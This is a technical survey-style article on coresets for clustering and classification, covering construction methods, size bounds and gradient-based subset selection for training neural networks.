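A stable coreset is intermediate between a strong and a weak one, and handles constraints without preserving costs. For any two candidates c and c′, if the cost of c on the summary is at most 1 + ε times that of c′, then its cost on the full data is at most 1 + η times that of c′. *Stable coresets* (2025) shows that every strong coreset is stable and every stable coreset is weak, but not the other way round. For example, a stable coreset can leave out a far outlier that a strong coreset must include.

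The extra protection of a stable coreset may require few additional points. For the geometric median, the centre that minimises the sum of unsquared distances, Carmel, Krauthgamer and Petruschka prove that a random sample of about (1/ε²) log(1/ε) points is stable with probability at least 4/5. The best known bound for weak coresets from random samples is about the same. The difference is larger for the mean, where *Coresets for k-Means* puts the number of random points needed at about 1/ε² for a stable coreset and 1/ε for a weak one.

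### Checking a summary

An analyst who has both the finished summary S and the full data can easily check the summary for the smallest enclosing ball. The analyst computes the smallest ball around S, enlarges it by a factor of 1 + ε, and tests whether it contains every data point. For k-means with one centre, it is enough to compare the weighted mean of S with the mean of the full data.

With many k-means centres, it is hard to check whether one point set is a weak coreset of another. *An Empirical Evaluation of k-Means Coresets* (Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar, 2022) proves that this problem is co-NP-hard under the near-optimal definition with a sufficiently small constant ε. A single clustering with a low sum of squared distances on the summary and a high one on the data is enough to refute a summary, but confirming one requires ruling out every such clustering, which no efficient algorithm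 can do on all inputs unless P = NP. The short proof assumes that finding such a clustering is NP-hard, which Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar state as known and do not derive.

Later work sometimes states the result more broadly. *Experimental Evaluation of Fully Dynamic k-Means via Coresets* (2023) cites it as showing that it is hard to check whether a given set is a coreset, without specifying weak coresets. For strong coresets, Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar say only that the problem is "likely difficult", and point to a related geometric problem that is co-NP-hard.

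A common shortcut is to optimise on the summary and measure the solution's cost on the full data. A low cost shows that the summary led to a good solution, but gives little evidence about other candidates. A summary containing only k good centres would pass this test, even though its cost at those centres is zero.

Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar compared five constructions and found hardly any difference in the cost of the resulting solutions. They also measured distortion, the largest factor by which the cost on the summary and the true cost differ. On 3.7 million image features, with 10 centres and summaries of 2,000 points, a method that samples influential points more often had an average distortion of 1.01. Two methods that merge nearby points had distortions of 4.08 and 5.00. These figures are lower bounds, because the test included only five sets of centres for each summary.

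*Fault Tolerant Coresets* (Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and Shyam, 2026) reports "witnessed" distortion for summaries of taxi data with 50 centres, meaning the worst distortion found among the solutions tried. Its exact test uses two centres and a single column of people's ages. For larger problems, confidence in a summary has to come from a theorem about how it was built.

The two guarantees compare as follows:

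| | Uniform guarantee | Single-optimum guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What it promises | Every candidate's cost on S is within a factor 1 ± ε of its true cost | The best candidate on S costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum on D |
| Size for one k-means centre | Up to about 1/ε² points | Up to about 1/ε points |
| Size for the smallest enclosing ball | Exponential in the dimension | About 1/ε points in any dimension |
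| What an analyst can do with it | Optimise, add constraints later, estimate costs, merge summaries | Optimise once, for the problem the builder had in mind |

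## How coresets are built

Most theorems that guarantee a coreset rely on one of two kinds of construction. The first moves data points short distances so that many land in the same place and merge into a single weighted point. The second samples points at random, with probabilities that make it unlikely to miss an influential one. According to Feldman, greedy methods, such as the one for the smallest enclosing ball, suit problems with special structure.

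### Snapping points to a grid

Har-Peled and Mazumdar begin with a rough solution, a set of centres whose cost is within a constant factor of the optimum. It may have more than k centres, which makes it much easier to find than a good solution. The construction then has four steps:

1. Assign each data point to its nearest rough centre.
2. Around each rough centre, draw a cube about as wide as R, the typical distance from a point to its rough centre. Draw another cube twice as wide, and keep doubling until the cubes contain every point assigned to that centre.
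3. Divide the innermost cube, and each ring between one cube and the next, into equal cells. The width of a cell is a small fixed fraction of the width of its cube, and the fraction is proportional to ε.
4. In each cell that contains data, keep one point and give it a weight equal to the number of points in the cell.

The grid is therefore fine near the rough centres and coarse far away. Suppose the rough solution for the test dataset is a single centre at 0, where the cost is 20,098 and R is about 14. With ε = 0.1 and the constants in the paper, the innermost cells are 0.14 wide. If the 98 clean points lay evenly between −1 and +1, instead of at two exact values, the coreset would keep about 15 of them. Near the value 100, the cells are 2.2 wide, so two planted points half a unit apart would probably merge.

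The error stays small because each point moves only a little. If a point moves a distance h, its distance to the nearest centre changes by at most h, wherever the centres are. In k-median clustering, where the cost is the sum of unsquared distances, the total error is therefore at most the total distance moved. Points in the outer rings move by a small fraction of their distance to the rough centre, so their moves add up to a small fraction of the rough solution's cost. Points near a rough centre move by a small fraction of R, and since R is a typical distance, their moves also add up to a small fraction of that cost. The rough cost is at most a constant times the optimum, and no candidate costs less than the optimum. With suitable constants, the error is at most ε times the cost of any candidate.

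Squared distances need one more step, because if a point's distance to the nearest centre changes from a to b, its loss changes by |a − b|(a + b), which can be large when the candidate centres are far away. The point's own loss is also large in that case, so Har-Peled and Mazumdar compare the error of such a point with its loss under the candidate, and the error of the other points with the rough solution's loss.

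The number of rings grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. No point is farther than about √n · R from its rough centre, because a point beyond that would have a squared distance greater than the rough solution's entire sum of squared distances. The cubes reach that distance after about ½ log₂ n doublings, or ten for a million points. The main difficulty is the number of cells in each ring, which is on the order of (1/ε)^d in d dimensions. The whole coreset therefore has size O(kε^−d log n), where O(·) leaves out constant factors.

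With ε = 0.1, the factor ε^−d is 100 in the plane and ten billion in ten dimensions. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. The algorithm stores only cells that contain data, so the summary never grows larger than the dataset. But in high dimensions nearly every point has its own cell, so almost no points merge.

Bachem and colleagues describe a 2009 construction by Ke Chen that keeps the rings but drops the cells. It draws a uniform random sample from each ring and weights the sampled points so that they represent the whole ring. Points in one ring are about the same distance from the rough centre, so none matters much more than the others. The coreset's size is on the order of dk²ε^−2 log n, which grows only in proportion to the dimension d.

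### Why plain random sampling fails

Without the rings, random sampling is much less reliable. Uniform sampling draws m of the n points with equal probability and gives each a weight of n/m. For any candidate fixed in advance, the summary's cost is right on average, but a single sample may be far off.

Ten draws with replacement from the test dataset will usually miss both planted points. The summary's cost at c = 2 is then at most 900, compared with a true cost of 19,698. If at least one draw is a planted point, the summary's cost is over 96,000. Reducing the typical error at this centre to 10 per cent takes about 4,650 draws, although the dataset has only 100 points.

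Bachem and colleagues show that a uniform sample can miss a point that determines the cost, however large the dataset. They place n − 1 points at 0 and one point at 1, and put the centre at 0. The point at 1 then contributes the entire cost, so a summary without it has a cost of zero. A uniform sample needs about 0.7n draws for an even chance of including that point, and a sample that large has little advantage over the full dataset.

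### Sampling in proportion to influence

Importance sampling lets the builder choose a different probability p(x) for each point x, provided the probabilities add up to 1. The builder makes m independent draws, with replacement, and gives each drawn point a weight of 1/(m · p(x)). A point with a high probability comes up often but has a small weight each time. On average, the cost of the summary S at a fixed candidate c is

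E[f(S, c)] = m · Σ p(x) · loss(x, c)/(m · p(x)) = Σ loss(x, c) = f(D, c)

The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every point that can have a nonzero loss has a nonzero probability of being sampled. The choice of probabilities affects only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Probabilities that minimize this variation for one candidate may make it very large for another.

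Langberg and Schulman (2010), in *Universal ε-approximators for integrals*, solved this by considering the worst candidate for each point separately. The sensitivity of a point is the largest share of the total cost that it can account for under any candidate:

s(x) = max over all c of loss(x, c)/f(D, c)

The sensitivities sum to the total sensitivity, T, and each point x is sampled with probability p(x) = s(x)/T. Earlier theorems about random samples covered functions with a fixed upper limit. Langberg and Schulman extended them to non-negative functions that can grow without limit, such as the squared distance from a point to a centre.

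For one k-means centre, there is an exact formula for the sensitivity. Let V be the sum of squared deviations from the mean, let a = x − mean, and let t = c − mean. The loss of x is (a − t)², and the total cost is V + nt². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)² is at most (u₁² + u₂²)(v₁² + v₂²). Taking u₁ = a/√V, v₁ = √V, u₂ = −1/√n and v₂ = √n · t makes the left-hand side (a − t)², so

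(a − t)² ≤ (a²/V + 1/n) · (V + nt²)

Dividing by the total cost gives an upper limit on the share of x. The limit is exact, because the two sides are equal at t = −V/(na). Therefore

s(x) = 1/n + (x − mean)²/V

The term 1/n is each point's share of the total loss when the centre is so far away that all the losses are nearly equal. The other term depends on the point's distance from the mean. Each term sums to exactly 1 over the dataset, so the total sensitivity is 2 for any dataset whose points are not all identical, whatever its size or number of dimensions.

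In the test dataset the mean is 2 and V is 19,698. Each planted point is 98 from the mean, so its sensitivity is 0.01 + 9,604/19,698, or about 0.498. It reaches this share when the centre is at −0.01, almost exactly the mean of the clean data. Each clean point has a sensitivity of about 0.010. Dividing by the total sensitivity, 2, gives each planted point a probability of 0.249 and each clean point a probability of about 0.005. About half of all draws therefore land on the distant 2 per cent of points, which is a problem if an attacker planted them.

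Adding more clean data hardly changes this. With 980 clean points instead of 98, and still two planted ones, the sensitivity of a planted point falls from 0.498 to 0.477. The extra clean points add very little to V, so the planted points still account for most of the squared deviation.

The weights correct for the oversampling. In a sample of 100 draws, each draw of a planted point has a weight of about 0.04, and each draw of a clean point about 1.9 or 2.0. The planted points take up half of the sample, but their combined weight is 2 on average, the same as in the data, so they do not pull the centre any further than they did before.

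This choice of probabilities also limits the error of a single draw. A point's share of the cost at any candidate is at most s(x), so one draw gives an estimate of at most T times the true cost. For one centre, every draw gives an estimate between 0 and 2 times the true cost, and the typical relative error of m draws is at most 1/√m. Under uniform sampling, drawing a planted point gives an estimate 49 times too high when the centre is at c = 2. To reach a typical error of 10 per cent at that centre, importance sampling needs about 91 draws, while uniform sampling needs 4,650.

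A sample with a typical error of 10 per cent at each candidate may still fail to be a coreset with ε = 0.1. Suppose that 100 draws include 55 planted points, one standard deviation more than average, 24 points at −1 and 21 at +1. The summary's best centre is 2.41, and the cost of that centre on the full data is only 0.1 per cent above the optimum. But the summary's cost at c = 2 is 10.1 per cent too high. Its cost for a very distant centre is 10.1 per cent too low, because its weights add up to about 90 instead of 100. Four times as many draws would halve the typical errors.

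### Sensitivities for several centres

With more than one centre, the sensitivity has no simple formula, and computing it exactly may be as hard as the clustering problem itself. Feldman calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the usual way to bound sensitivities starts from a good solution, and the analyst wanted the coreset in order to find one. A rough solution is enough, as it was for the grid, because the guarantee still holds if the sensitivities are overestimated, though the sample has to be larger.

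Bachem and colleagues recommend D²-sampling for finding a rough k-means solution. It picks the first centre uniformly at random from the data points, then picks each further centre from them with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. The expected value of the k-means objective is at most 8(log₂ k + 2) times the optimum.

Given a rough solution B that has k centres and costs at most α times the optimum, Bachem and colleagues prove that

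s(x) ≤ 2α · loss(x, B)/f(D, B) + 4α · (average loss in x's cluster)/f(D, B) + 4/(number of points in x's cluster)

A point can therefore have a high sensitivity because it is far from its rough centre, because its cluster is spread out, or because its cluster is small. A point in a small cluster may lie exactly at its rough centre, but if a candidate solution has no centre near the cluster, each of its few points can account for a large share of the total error. Summed over the dataset, the three terms come to 6α + 4k. With D²-sampling, α grows only with log k, so the total sensitivity is of the order of k, however many points there are.

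The test dataset is small enough to compare this bound with the exact sensitivities for two centres. The points at any one of its three locations can account for the entire cost, because the two centres can be placed on the other two locations. The two planted points share one location, so each has a sensitivity of 1/2. Each of the other locations holds 49 clean points, so each clean point has a sensitivity of 1/49. The sensitivities add up to 3, and an exact sampler would make a third of its draws at each location. Computed from the best pair of centres, 0 and 100, the general bound is 2 for each planted point and 0.10 for each clean point, which adds up to 14, so the planted points receive 29 per cent of the draws instead of 33.

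D²-sampling depends on squared distances, but Feldman and Langberg developed a more general approach in *A Unified Framework for Approximating and Clustering Data* (2011). As Feldman explains, their method finds a rough solution to a wide range of problems by computing a solution from a small uniform sample, removing the half of the data closest to it, and repeating the process on the rest until no points remain. The rough solution combines the solutions from every round. Early samples may miss an isolated group, but the group stays in the data while points closer to the early solutions are removed. If the early rounds on the test dataset find only clean centres, about three points remain after five halvings, and two of them are the planted ones.

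### From one candidate to every candidate

So far the calculations concern a candidate fixed in advance. For that case, Bachem and colleagues use a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities to show that the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

m ≥ T²/(2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

For one centre, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,060 draws. Covering a million candidate centres at once requires a δ a million times smaller, but δ appears only inside the logarithm, so the number of draws rises less than fourfold, to about 3,820.

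The proof handles the infinitely many remaining candidates with a finite net of representatives. An error of at most ε/2 on the net ensures an error of at most ε everywhere. The net has roughly (1/ε)^v members, where v measures the complexity of the family of candidates, so the logarithm of its size is only about v · log(1/ε).

The number v is a dimension in the sense of learning theory. It measures how many subsets of the data can be formed by choosing a candidate and a threshold and taking every point whose loss is below the threshold. If n points have at most about n^v such subsets, the dimension is v. For one centre on a line, each subset is a run of consecutive points, and v is about 2. A hundred distinct points have 5,050 such runs, out of about 10^30 possible subsets. For k centres in d dimensions, v is roughly dk.

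Bachem and colleagues point out a small error in some early coreset papers. These papers bounded the dimension by dk, but the sampling theorem they relied on uses a slightly different definition of dimension. Under that definition, Bachem and colleagues could prove only a bound of order dk log k.

Feldman and Langberg extended the method to many problems. Their procedure finds a rough solution, uses it to bound the sensitivities, and then samples. They linked it to the older theory of uniform samples by rescaling the data, which is like replacing each point with a number of copies proportional to its sensitivity and then sampling uniformly from the copies. In the test dataset, each planted point would have about 49 copies for every copy of a clean point. After the rescaling, no copy can dominate the cost, so the theorems for uniform sampling apply.

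In that framework the size of the coreset grows with the square of the total sensitivity. Braverman, Feldman and Lang (2016), in *New Frameworks for Offline and Streaming Coreset Constructions*, reduced this to nearly linear growth. They proved that the sample is an ε-coreset with probability at least 1 − δ if, for a suitable constant C,

m ≥ C · (T/ε²) · (v log T + log(1/δ))

The bound improves because the simple inequality allows for estimates that vary freely between 0 and T times the true cost, but their average is exactly the true cost. Most estimates must therefore be far below T times the true cost. When they are expressed as multiples of the true cost, their variance is at most T − 1, which is much less than T² when T is large. For k-means, where T is of the order of k, the improvement is nearly a factor of k.

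### Summarising a stream

All these constructions need access to the whole dataset at once. To handle a stream, Har-Peled and Mazumdar used merge-and-reduce, which only compresses small sets. It works because coresets can be merged and then compressed again.

The procedure works like counting in binary. The program reads and stores a block of, say, 1,000 points. When it has two blocks, it merges and compresses them into one summary at level 1. When it has two summaries at level 1, it merges and compresses them into one at level 2, and so on. After 1,024 blocks, or just over a million points, a single summary at level 10 represents the whole stream. At any moment the program holds only a few summaries at each level.

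Each original point has by then gone through ten compressions, and the errors multiply. If each compression has an error of 10 per cent, the final cost could be too high by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1^10) or too low by a factor of nearly 3. To keep the final error near 10 per cent, each compression must have an error of about 1 per cent. If a coreset's size grows with 1/ε², this tenfold reduction in error makes every coreset a hundred times larger. In general, the program uses ε/log n in place of ε. The failure probability δ of each compression also adds up over the 1,023 compressions, but this matters much less because the size grows only with log(1/δ).

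Merge-and-reduce also makes slow constructions usable. If the construction runs on only a few thousand points at a time, each run takes a bounded time, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the stream. This is how a paper can claim linear running time when its main theorem gives n^5, a claim that Feldman notes readers often question.

Braverman and colleagues avoid repeated compression for clustering problems by sampling directly from the stream. A point's loss at a given candidate never changes, while the total loss can only grow as more points arrive, so the point's sensitivity can only fall. A program can therefore thin out its sample as the stream goes on and never needs to recover a point it has discarded. It needs a rough solution that permanently assigns each new point to a centre as it arrives, because the program may soon discard the point. For their k-means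 construction, this adds only about k log n points to storage, whereas merge-and-reduce multiplies storage by a power of log n.

### How small a coreset can be

For k-means in ordinary Euclidean space, researchers now know the best possible size up to logarithmic factors. It is of the order of

min(k^1.5 ε^−2, k ε^−4)

and depends on neither the number of points nor the number of dimensions. Some datasets need a coreset this large, and none needs a larger one. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two expressions are about 3,160 and 100,000, so the order is 3,160. The first expression is the smaller one whenever ε is below k^−1/4, which for ten centres is 0.56. These are orders of magnitude, because the theorems leave out constants as well as logarithms.

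The table compares earlier results for ten centres, ε = 0.1 and a million points. It leaves out constants, and the last row also leaves out logarithmic factors, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Construction | Order of size | 2 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid around rough centres | kε^−d log n | 20,000 | 2 × 10^102 |
| Uniform samples from rings | dk²ε^−2 log n | 400,000 | 20 million |
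| Sensitivity sampling, 2010 | d²k³ε^−2 | 400,000 | 1 billion |
| Sensitivity sampling, 2016 | k log k · min(k/ε, d) · ε^−2 | 7,000 | 330,000 |
| Best possible, settled in 2026 | min(k^1.5 ε^−2, kε^−4) | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The first step towards making a coreset's size independent of the dimension d was to project the data onto a well-chosen subspace of about k/ε dimensions, which nearly preserves the cost of every set of k centres. Braverman and colleagues used this projection to build a coreset of actual data points whose size depended on neither n nor d. Later proofs improved the dependence on k, and *Improved Coresets for Euclidean k-Means* (Cohen-Addad, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) lowered it from k² to k^1.5, which gives the present upper bound.

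At that time the best lower bound was kε^−2, or 1,000 points in the example. Many expected this to be the true answer, partly because the 1.5 looked unnatural. *On Optimal Coreset Construction for Euclidean (k,z)-Clustering* (2022) quoted the view that there was "stronger evidence" for kε^−2, but went on to disprove that answer for larger values of ε. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) closed the remaining gap for smaller values in *Tight Coreset Bounds for (k, z)-Clustering in Euclidean and Doubling Metrics*. In *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces*, Huang, Li and Wu (2026) gave a second proof of the lower bound with smaller logarithmic losses, and showed that summaries that must also allow for outlier removal can need more points.

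The lower bounds rely on datasets in which many clusters contain the same pattern of small offsets from their middles. One candidate centre can then serve the points with a given offset in many clusters. If a summary discards half of the points, an opponent who knows which ones can shift the candidate centres slightly so that the discarded points contribute less to the cost than the kept ones. The summary then overstates the cost. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the total weight has to match the number of points.

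To extend this argument to smaller errors, Hu and colleagues needed datasets with more points. They repeated each point many times, giving each copy a slightly different offset because a summary can replace identical points with a single weighted one. They also designed a fixed family of candidates, at least one of which exposes the missing points whatever weights the summary uses.

Bansal and colleagues prove that sensitivity sampling, a simple construction, achieves the best possible coreset size. *Sensitivity Sampling with Predictions for k-Means Clustering* obtains a size of the same order with its own version of the method.

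Ordinary data often need fewer points than these worst cases. In *When is Uniform Sampling Optimal?*, Hu, Huang and Xu (2026) study data from a mixture of k round, bell-shaped clusters. If the clusters have similar sizes and spreads, and the number of dimensions is at least log k, a uniform sample of kε^−2 points, up to logarithmic factors, is a strong coreset with probability at least 0.9. This holds even if the clusters overlap. But when clusters are stretched more in some directions than others, uniform sampling can need as many points as the general worst case.

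Even for round clusters, the uniform sample has to grow with 1/π, where π is the fraction of the data in the smallest cluster. With ten clusters of equal spread, the bound on the sample size is about fifty times larger if the smallest cluster holds one point in a thousand instead of one in ten. Sensitivity sampling avoids this increase by giving points in the small cluster a higher probability of being sampled.

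## What is left of the guarantee for classifiers and neural networks

Coresets for k-means can be small because the sensitivities add up to about k, however many points there are. A centre that is far from one point is also far from that point's neighbours, so a point with many close neighbours never accounts for much of the loss. A classifier's loss, by contrast, can be almost zero on every example but one, and in some datasets any example can be the exception. The sensitivities then add up to nearly the number of examples in the dataset.

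Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, is the simplest case. It gives each input a score, which is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. A candidate solution β consists of these weights and the constant. If the label is written as +1 or −1, multiplying the score by the label gives the margin m, which is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is

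loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

This is 0.69 at a margin of zero, about 0.00005 at a margin of +10 and about 10 at a margin of −10.

### When any point can be the only mistake

If 100 points, all labelled +1, are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. A classifier with that line as its boundary can misclassify that point and get the other 99 right. If the line runs midway between the point and the chord joining its two neighbours, and the score changes by 10,000 per unit of distance from the line, the isolated point has a loss of 9.87 and the other 99 have a combined loss of about 0.0001. A summary that omits the isolated point therefore underestimates the total loss by a factor of tens of thousands. Increasing the other points' weights enough to correct this would make the estimate badly wrong for other lines. This is true of every point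 on the circle, so a weighted subset has to keep all 100 to meet the guarantee.

Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, turned a similar arrangement into a proof that also covers summaries with invented points. A sender has a string of n bits and a receiver wants to know one of them, but the sender doesn't know which. For each bit that is 1, the sender puts a point labelled +1 at the matching position on a circle. The sender then passes on a coreset of these points. To read bit i, the receiver adds one point labelled −1, just inside the circle at position i:

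- If the sender put a point there, that point and its neighbours surround the new one. No line can separate the classes, so the cost is at least ln 2, or 0.69.
- If the sender left the position empty, a line can cut off the new point, and the cost can be as close to zero as the receiver likes.

The receiver can therefore recover any bit from the coreset, and by a known theorem, a message that allows this needs on the order of n bits. Each point takes about log n bits to store, so the coreset needs at least on the order of n/log n points, even in the plane. A larger ε doesn't help, because no finite multiple of a loss near zero reaches 0.69. Munteanu and colleagues add that a small change to the proof also rules out any finite additive error, so lightweight coresets fail too.

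### How much the classes overlap

The bad case depends on a candidate that gets nearly everything right. Munteanu and colleagues therefore introduced a number, μ, that measures how close a dataset comes to allowing one:

μ = the largest value, over all β, of (sum of the positive margins) / (sum of the sizes of the negative margins)

If some line separates the classes perfectly, μ is infinite. If μ is finite, the margins of misclassified points always make up at least 1/(1 + μ) of the total, which sets a lower bound on the loss. A single point can then account for only a limited share of the loss, and the total sensitivity is on the order of μd, where d is the number of features. Unbalanced classes also raise μ, which is at least 999 for a dataset with 999 legitimate messages for every spam message.

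The test dataset becomes a classification problem if the points at −1 are labelled negative and those at +1 positive. The 98 clean points are separable, so their μ is infinite. If the attacker labels the two points at 100 negative, no boundary classifies every point correctly, and μ falls to about 2.06. Two badly mislabelled points can therefore make a dataset much easier to summarise. But the summary has to represent them, because a steep enough classifier makes the losses on the clean points negligible, and each planted point then contributes about half of the total loss.

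The first constructions needed far more points than later ones. *Coresets for Classification* (2021) reduced the number by sampling according to Lewis weights, which measure how much a row of data matters for preserving sums of absolute scores. Munteanu and Omlor (2024), in *Optimal bounds for ℓₚ sensitivity sampling via ℓ₂ augmentation*, reduced it further to μd/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The table shows these bounds for KDD Cup '99, a dataset of 494,021 network connections with 41 features, using ε = 0.1 and omitting constants and logarithms. Munteanu and colleagues estimated μ at about 35 for this dataset.

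| Year | Order of size | KDD Cup '99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | μ³d³/ε⁴ | 30 trillion |
| 2021 | μ²d/ε² | 5 million |
| 2022 | μd³/ε² | 240 million |
| 2024 | μd/ε² | 144,000 |

Only the last figure is smaller than the dataset itself. In the 2018 experiments, however, solutions found on samples of at most a sixteenth of these data had a loss within 4 per cent of the optimum. Solutions from uniform samples and from samples based on k-means sensitivities stayed more than 15 per cent above it. That comparison covers only the solution found on each sample, so it gives little evidence about other candidate solutions.

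Munteanu and Omlor's improvement came from mixing two kinds of sensitivity. The first is a point's largest share of the sum of absolute scores, which matters because the logistic loss of a badly misclassified point grows in proportion to its margin. Sampling by this share alone can fail when two parts of the dataset each need about d sampled points but the shares in one part have a much larger total, so most draws come from that part. The second is a point's largest share of the sum of squared scores, and adding it corrects the imbalance. A small uniform term covers points that many candidates classify with modest confidence.

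The dependence on μ is unavoidable. *Online Lewis Weight Sampling* (2022) proved that mergeable coresets need on the order of μ bits, up to logarithmic factors, even for a constant-factor approximation. *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (Dexter, Drineas and Khanna, 2024) extended this to every data structure, with lower bounds of about dμ when ε is constant and about d/ε² when μ is constant. Neither bound contains all three factors of the best construction. The 2024 paper also gave an efficient linear program for computing μ, which refuted a conjecture by Munteanu and colleagues that μ is hard to compute. In its experiments, the older approximate methods could be substantially wrong, so the estimate of 35 may be wrong too.

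Adding a penalty on large parameters makes small coresets possible again, without any condition on μ. Suppose the objective is the average loss plus ‖β‖²/κ, where ‖β‖ is the length of β and a larger κ means a weaker penalty. In the circle example, β has a length of at least 10,000. With κ = 100, the penalty is therefore at least a million, while the average loss is about 0.1. The guarantee allows an error of ε times the whole objective, so missing the isolated point no longer violates it.

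*Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification* (Alishahi, Munteanu and colleagues, 2026) determines the required sample size for several losses and penalties, up to logarithmic factors. For logistic loss with this penalty, it is κ/ε², or about 10,000 points for κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, if the data points have an average length of about 1. This bound does not depend on the number of features. The best earlier dimension-free bound, from *No Dimensional Sampling Coresets for Classification* (2024), grew with κ³. If no data point is longer than a fixed limit, uniform sampling is enough.

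Whether a coreset exists can still depend on the penalty. The ReLU loss is zero for a correct prediction and equals the size of the margin for a wrong one. Alishahi and colleagues show that with this loss and a squared penalty, some datasets have no summary smaller than the data itself. Halving β halves the loss but quarters the penalty, so for very small β the penalty is negligible and the circle example applies again. A penalty of ‖β‖/κ shrinks at the same rate as the loss, and the required size is then κ²/ε².

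### Matching the gradient

The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear classifier. If the network classifies all its training examples correctly, that layer separates them, so for two classes μ is infinite on the features the layer receives. The results for penalised classifiers could still apply to the last layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen. They do not cover training the whole network, because the features change during training.

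Researchers have therefore tried to preserve the gradient of the loss instead of the cost. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Networks learn by gradient descent, which moves the parameters in the opposite direction at each training step. If a weighted subset has nearly the same total gradient as the full dataset, a step on the subset is nearly the same as a step on the full dataset.

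Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, built a method called CRAIG on this idea. It looks for a small subset S with weights γ such that, for every parameter setting w in an allowed region,

‖ Σ ∇loss(x, w) over the dataset − Σ γ(x) ∇loss(x, w) over S ‖ ≤ ε

where ∇ stands for the gradient. This ε is a fixed amount of gradient error, not a percentage of the cost.

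Searching for the best subset directly is infeasible, so CRAIG minimises an upper limit on the error. It assigns every example to the selected example with the most similar gradient. Replacing one gradient with the other causes an error no larger than the distance between them, so the total error is at most the sum of these distances. The examples that minimise this sum are called the medoids of the gradients. Each selected example's weight is the number of examples assigned to it, including itself. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* uses the same medoids in a defence against poisoning.

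Minimising the total distance is equivalent to maximising a facility-location function, named after the problem of placing depots so that every customer has one nearby:

F(S) = Σ over all examples i of the largest similarity between i and any member of S

Each new member adds less to F as S grows, a property called submodularity. Because of this, a greedy method that always adds the example that increases F the most reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible F for a given size of S.

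The one-centre problem is a convenient check because the gradient of (x − c)² is 2(c − x), so the distance between two points' gradients is the same at every c. On the test dataset, the greedy method first picks a point at +1. Adding a point at −1 would then reduce the total distance between gradients by 196, while adding a planted point at 100 would reduce it by 396, so the method picks the planted point next. The resulting weights are 98 on +1 and 2 on 100. As shown earlier, this summary is a valid coreset at ε = 0.1 even though it omits every point at −1. Its gradient differs from the full dataset's by exactly 196 at every centre.

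For convex problems, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that training on S converges at the same rate per pass as training on the full data. They assume that the total objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount σ in every direction. They also assume that each example's loss is convex with a gradient that changes smoothly, that the step size shrinks gradually, and that the gradient error is at most ε throughout the allowed region. The parameters then end up within 2ε/σ of the optimum, and more training does not remove the remaining error. In the one-centre problem σ is 200, so 2ε/σ is 1.96, and the summary's best centre is 0.98 from the true one.

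For several linear models, the gradient distances can be bounded in advance, because two examples with the same label have similar gradients if their inputs are close. CRAIG can then choose the subset before training starts. On a dataset of 581,012 forest measurements, logistic regression on a tenth of the data reached a similar loss about three times faster than on all of it. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues note that in the worst case the subset may need to include almost every example.

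### A guarantee near the current parameters

In a deep network, the distances between gradients change with the parameters w, so no single calculation covers every w. CRAIG estimates the distances from the last layer, where the gradient is essentially the predicted probabilities minus the true label, and selects a new subset after every pass through the data or every few passes. When CRAIG selected half of the images of handwritten digits at each pass, a small network trained two to three times faster. The convergence theorem does not apply to this version because a deep network's objective is not convex.

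The match also weakens as training moves away from the parameters at which CRAIG selected the examples. Suppose moving the parameters a distance h changes each example's gradient by at most Lh. With n examples and weights that add up to n, the gradient error can grow from ε to as much as ε + 2nLh. An ε-coreset's guarantee, by contrast, holds however far the parameters move.

GRAD-MATCH, a related method, shows that matching the gradient at one point can mean little. CRAIG minimises an upper limit on the gradient error, while GRAD-MATCH minimises the error itself, so the errors of different examples can cancel. It begins with the full gradient, picks the example whose gradient best matches what remains, subtracts that example's weighted gradient, and repeats. An extra term discourages large weights.

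Without that extra term, this procedure selects a single planted point from the test dataset at c = 0, the point at 100, and gives it weight 2. The clean points' gradients cancel at c = 0, and the weighted point has the same gradient as the full dataset, −400. At c = 2 the full gradient is zero but the summary's is −392, so further steps on the same summary would move the centre towards 100. The method therefore has to select again before the centre has moved far. According to *KAKURENBO* (2023), GRAD-MATCH selects only at intervals, to save computation, and the model trains on the same subset in between.

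Theorems for deep networks often assume the property that a coreset theorem would have to prove. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) averages the subset's gradients over several randomly perturbed copies of the parameters. (The term "stable coresets" has a different meaning in clustering.) The paper's convergence proof assumes that the subset's gradient has bounded variance and equals the full gradient on average. A uniform random sample meets the second condition, but a subset chosen by a fixed rule generally does not.

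### The other meaning of "coreset"

In deep learning, "coreset" usually has a much looser meaning. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines coreset selection as finding a subset of a given size such that a model trained on it does as well as possible on new data. A method can pursue this goal without proving anything about how close it comes. Most work under this name has no ε, and often no weights either.

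The survey divides the methods by whether they use signals from training. Random selection and geometric coverage need no training on the dataset. Methods that use training signals include scores for individual examples, estimates of distance to the decision boundary, submodular functions (such as facility location), gradient matching, and bilevel methods, which choose the subset that gives the best results on held-out data. Separate methods work without labels, often by using clustering to assign provisional ones.

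| Criterion | What it measures | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count | How often the model gets an example right and later gets it wrong | The most often forgotten examples |
| Gradient norm (GraNd) | The average length of the example's gradient at a chosen stage of training | The largest gradients |
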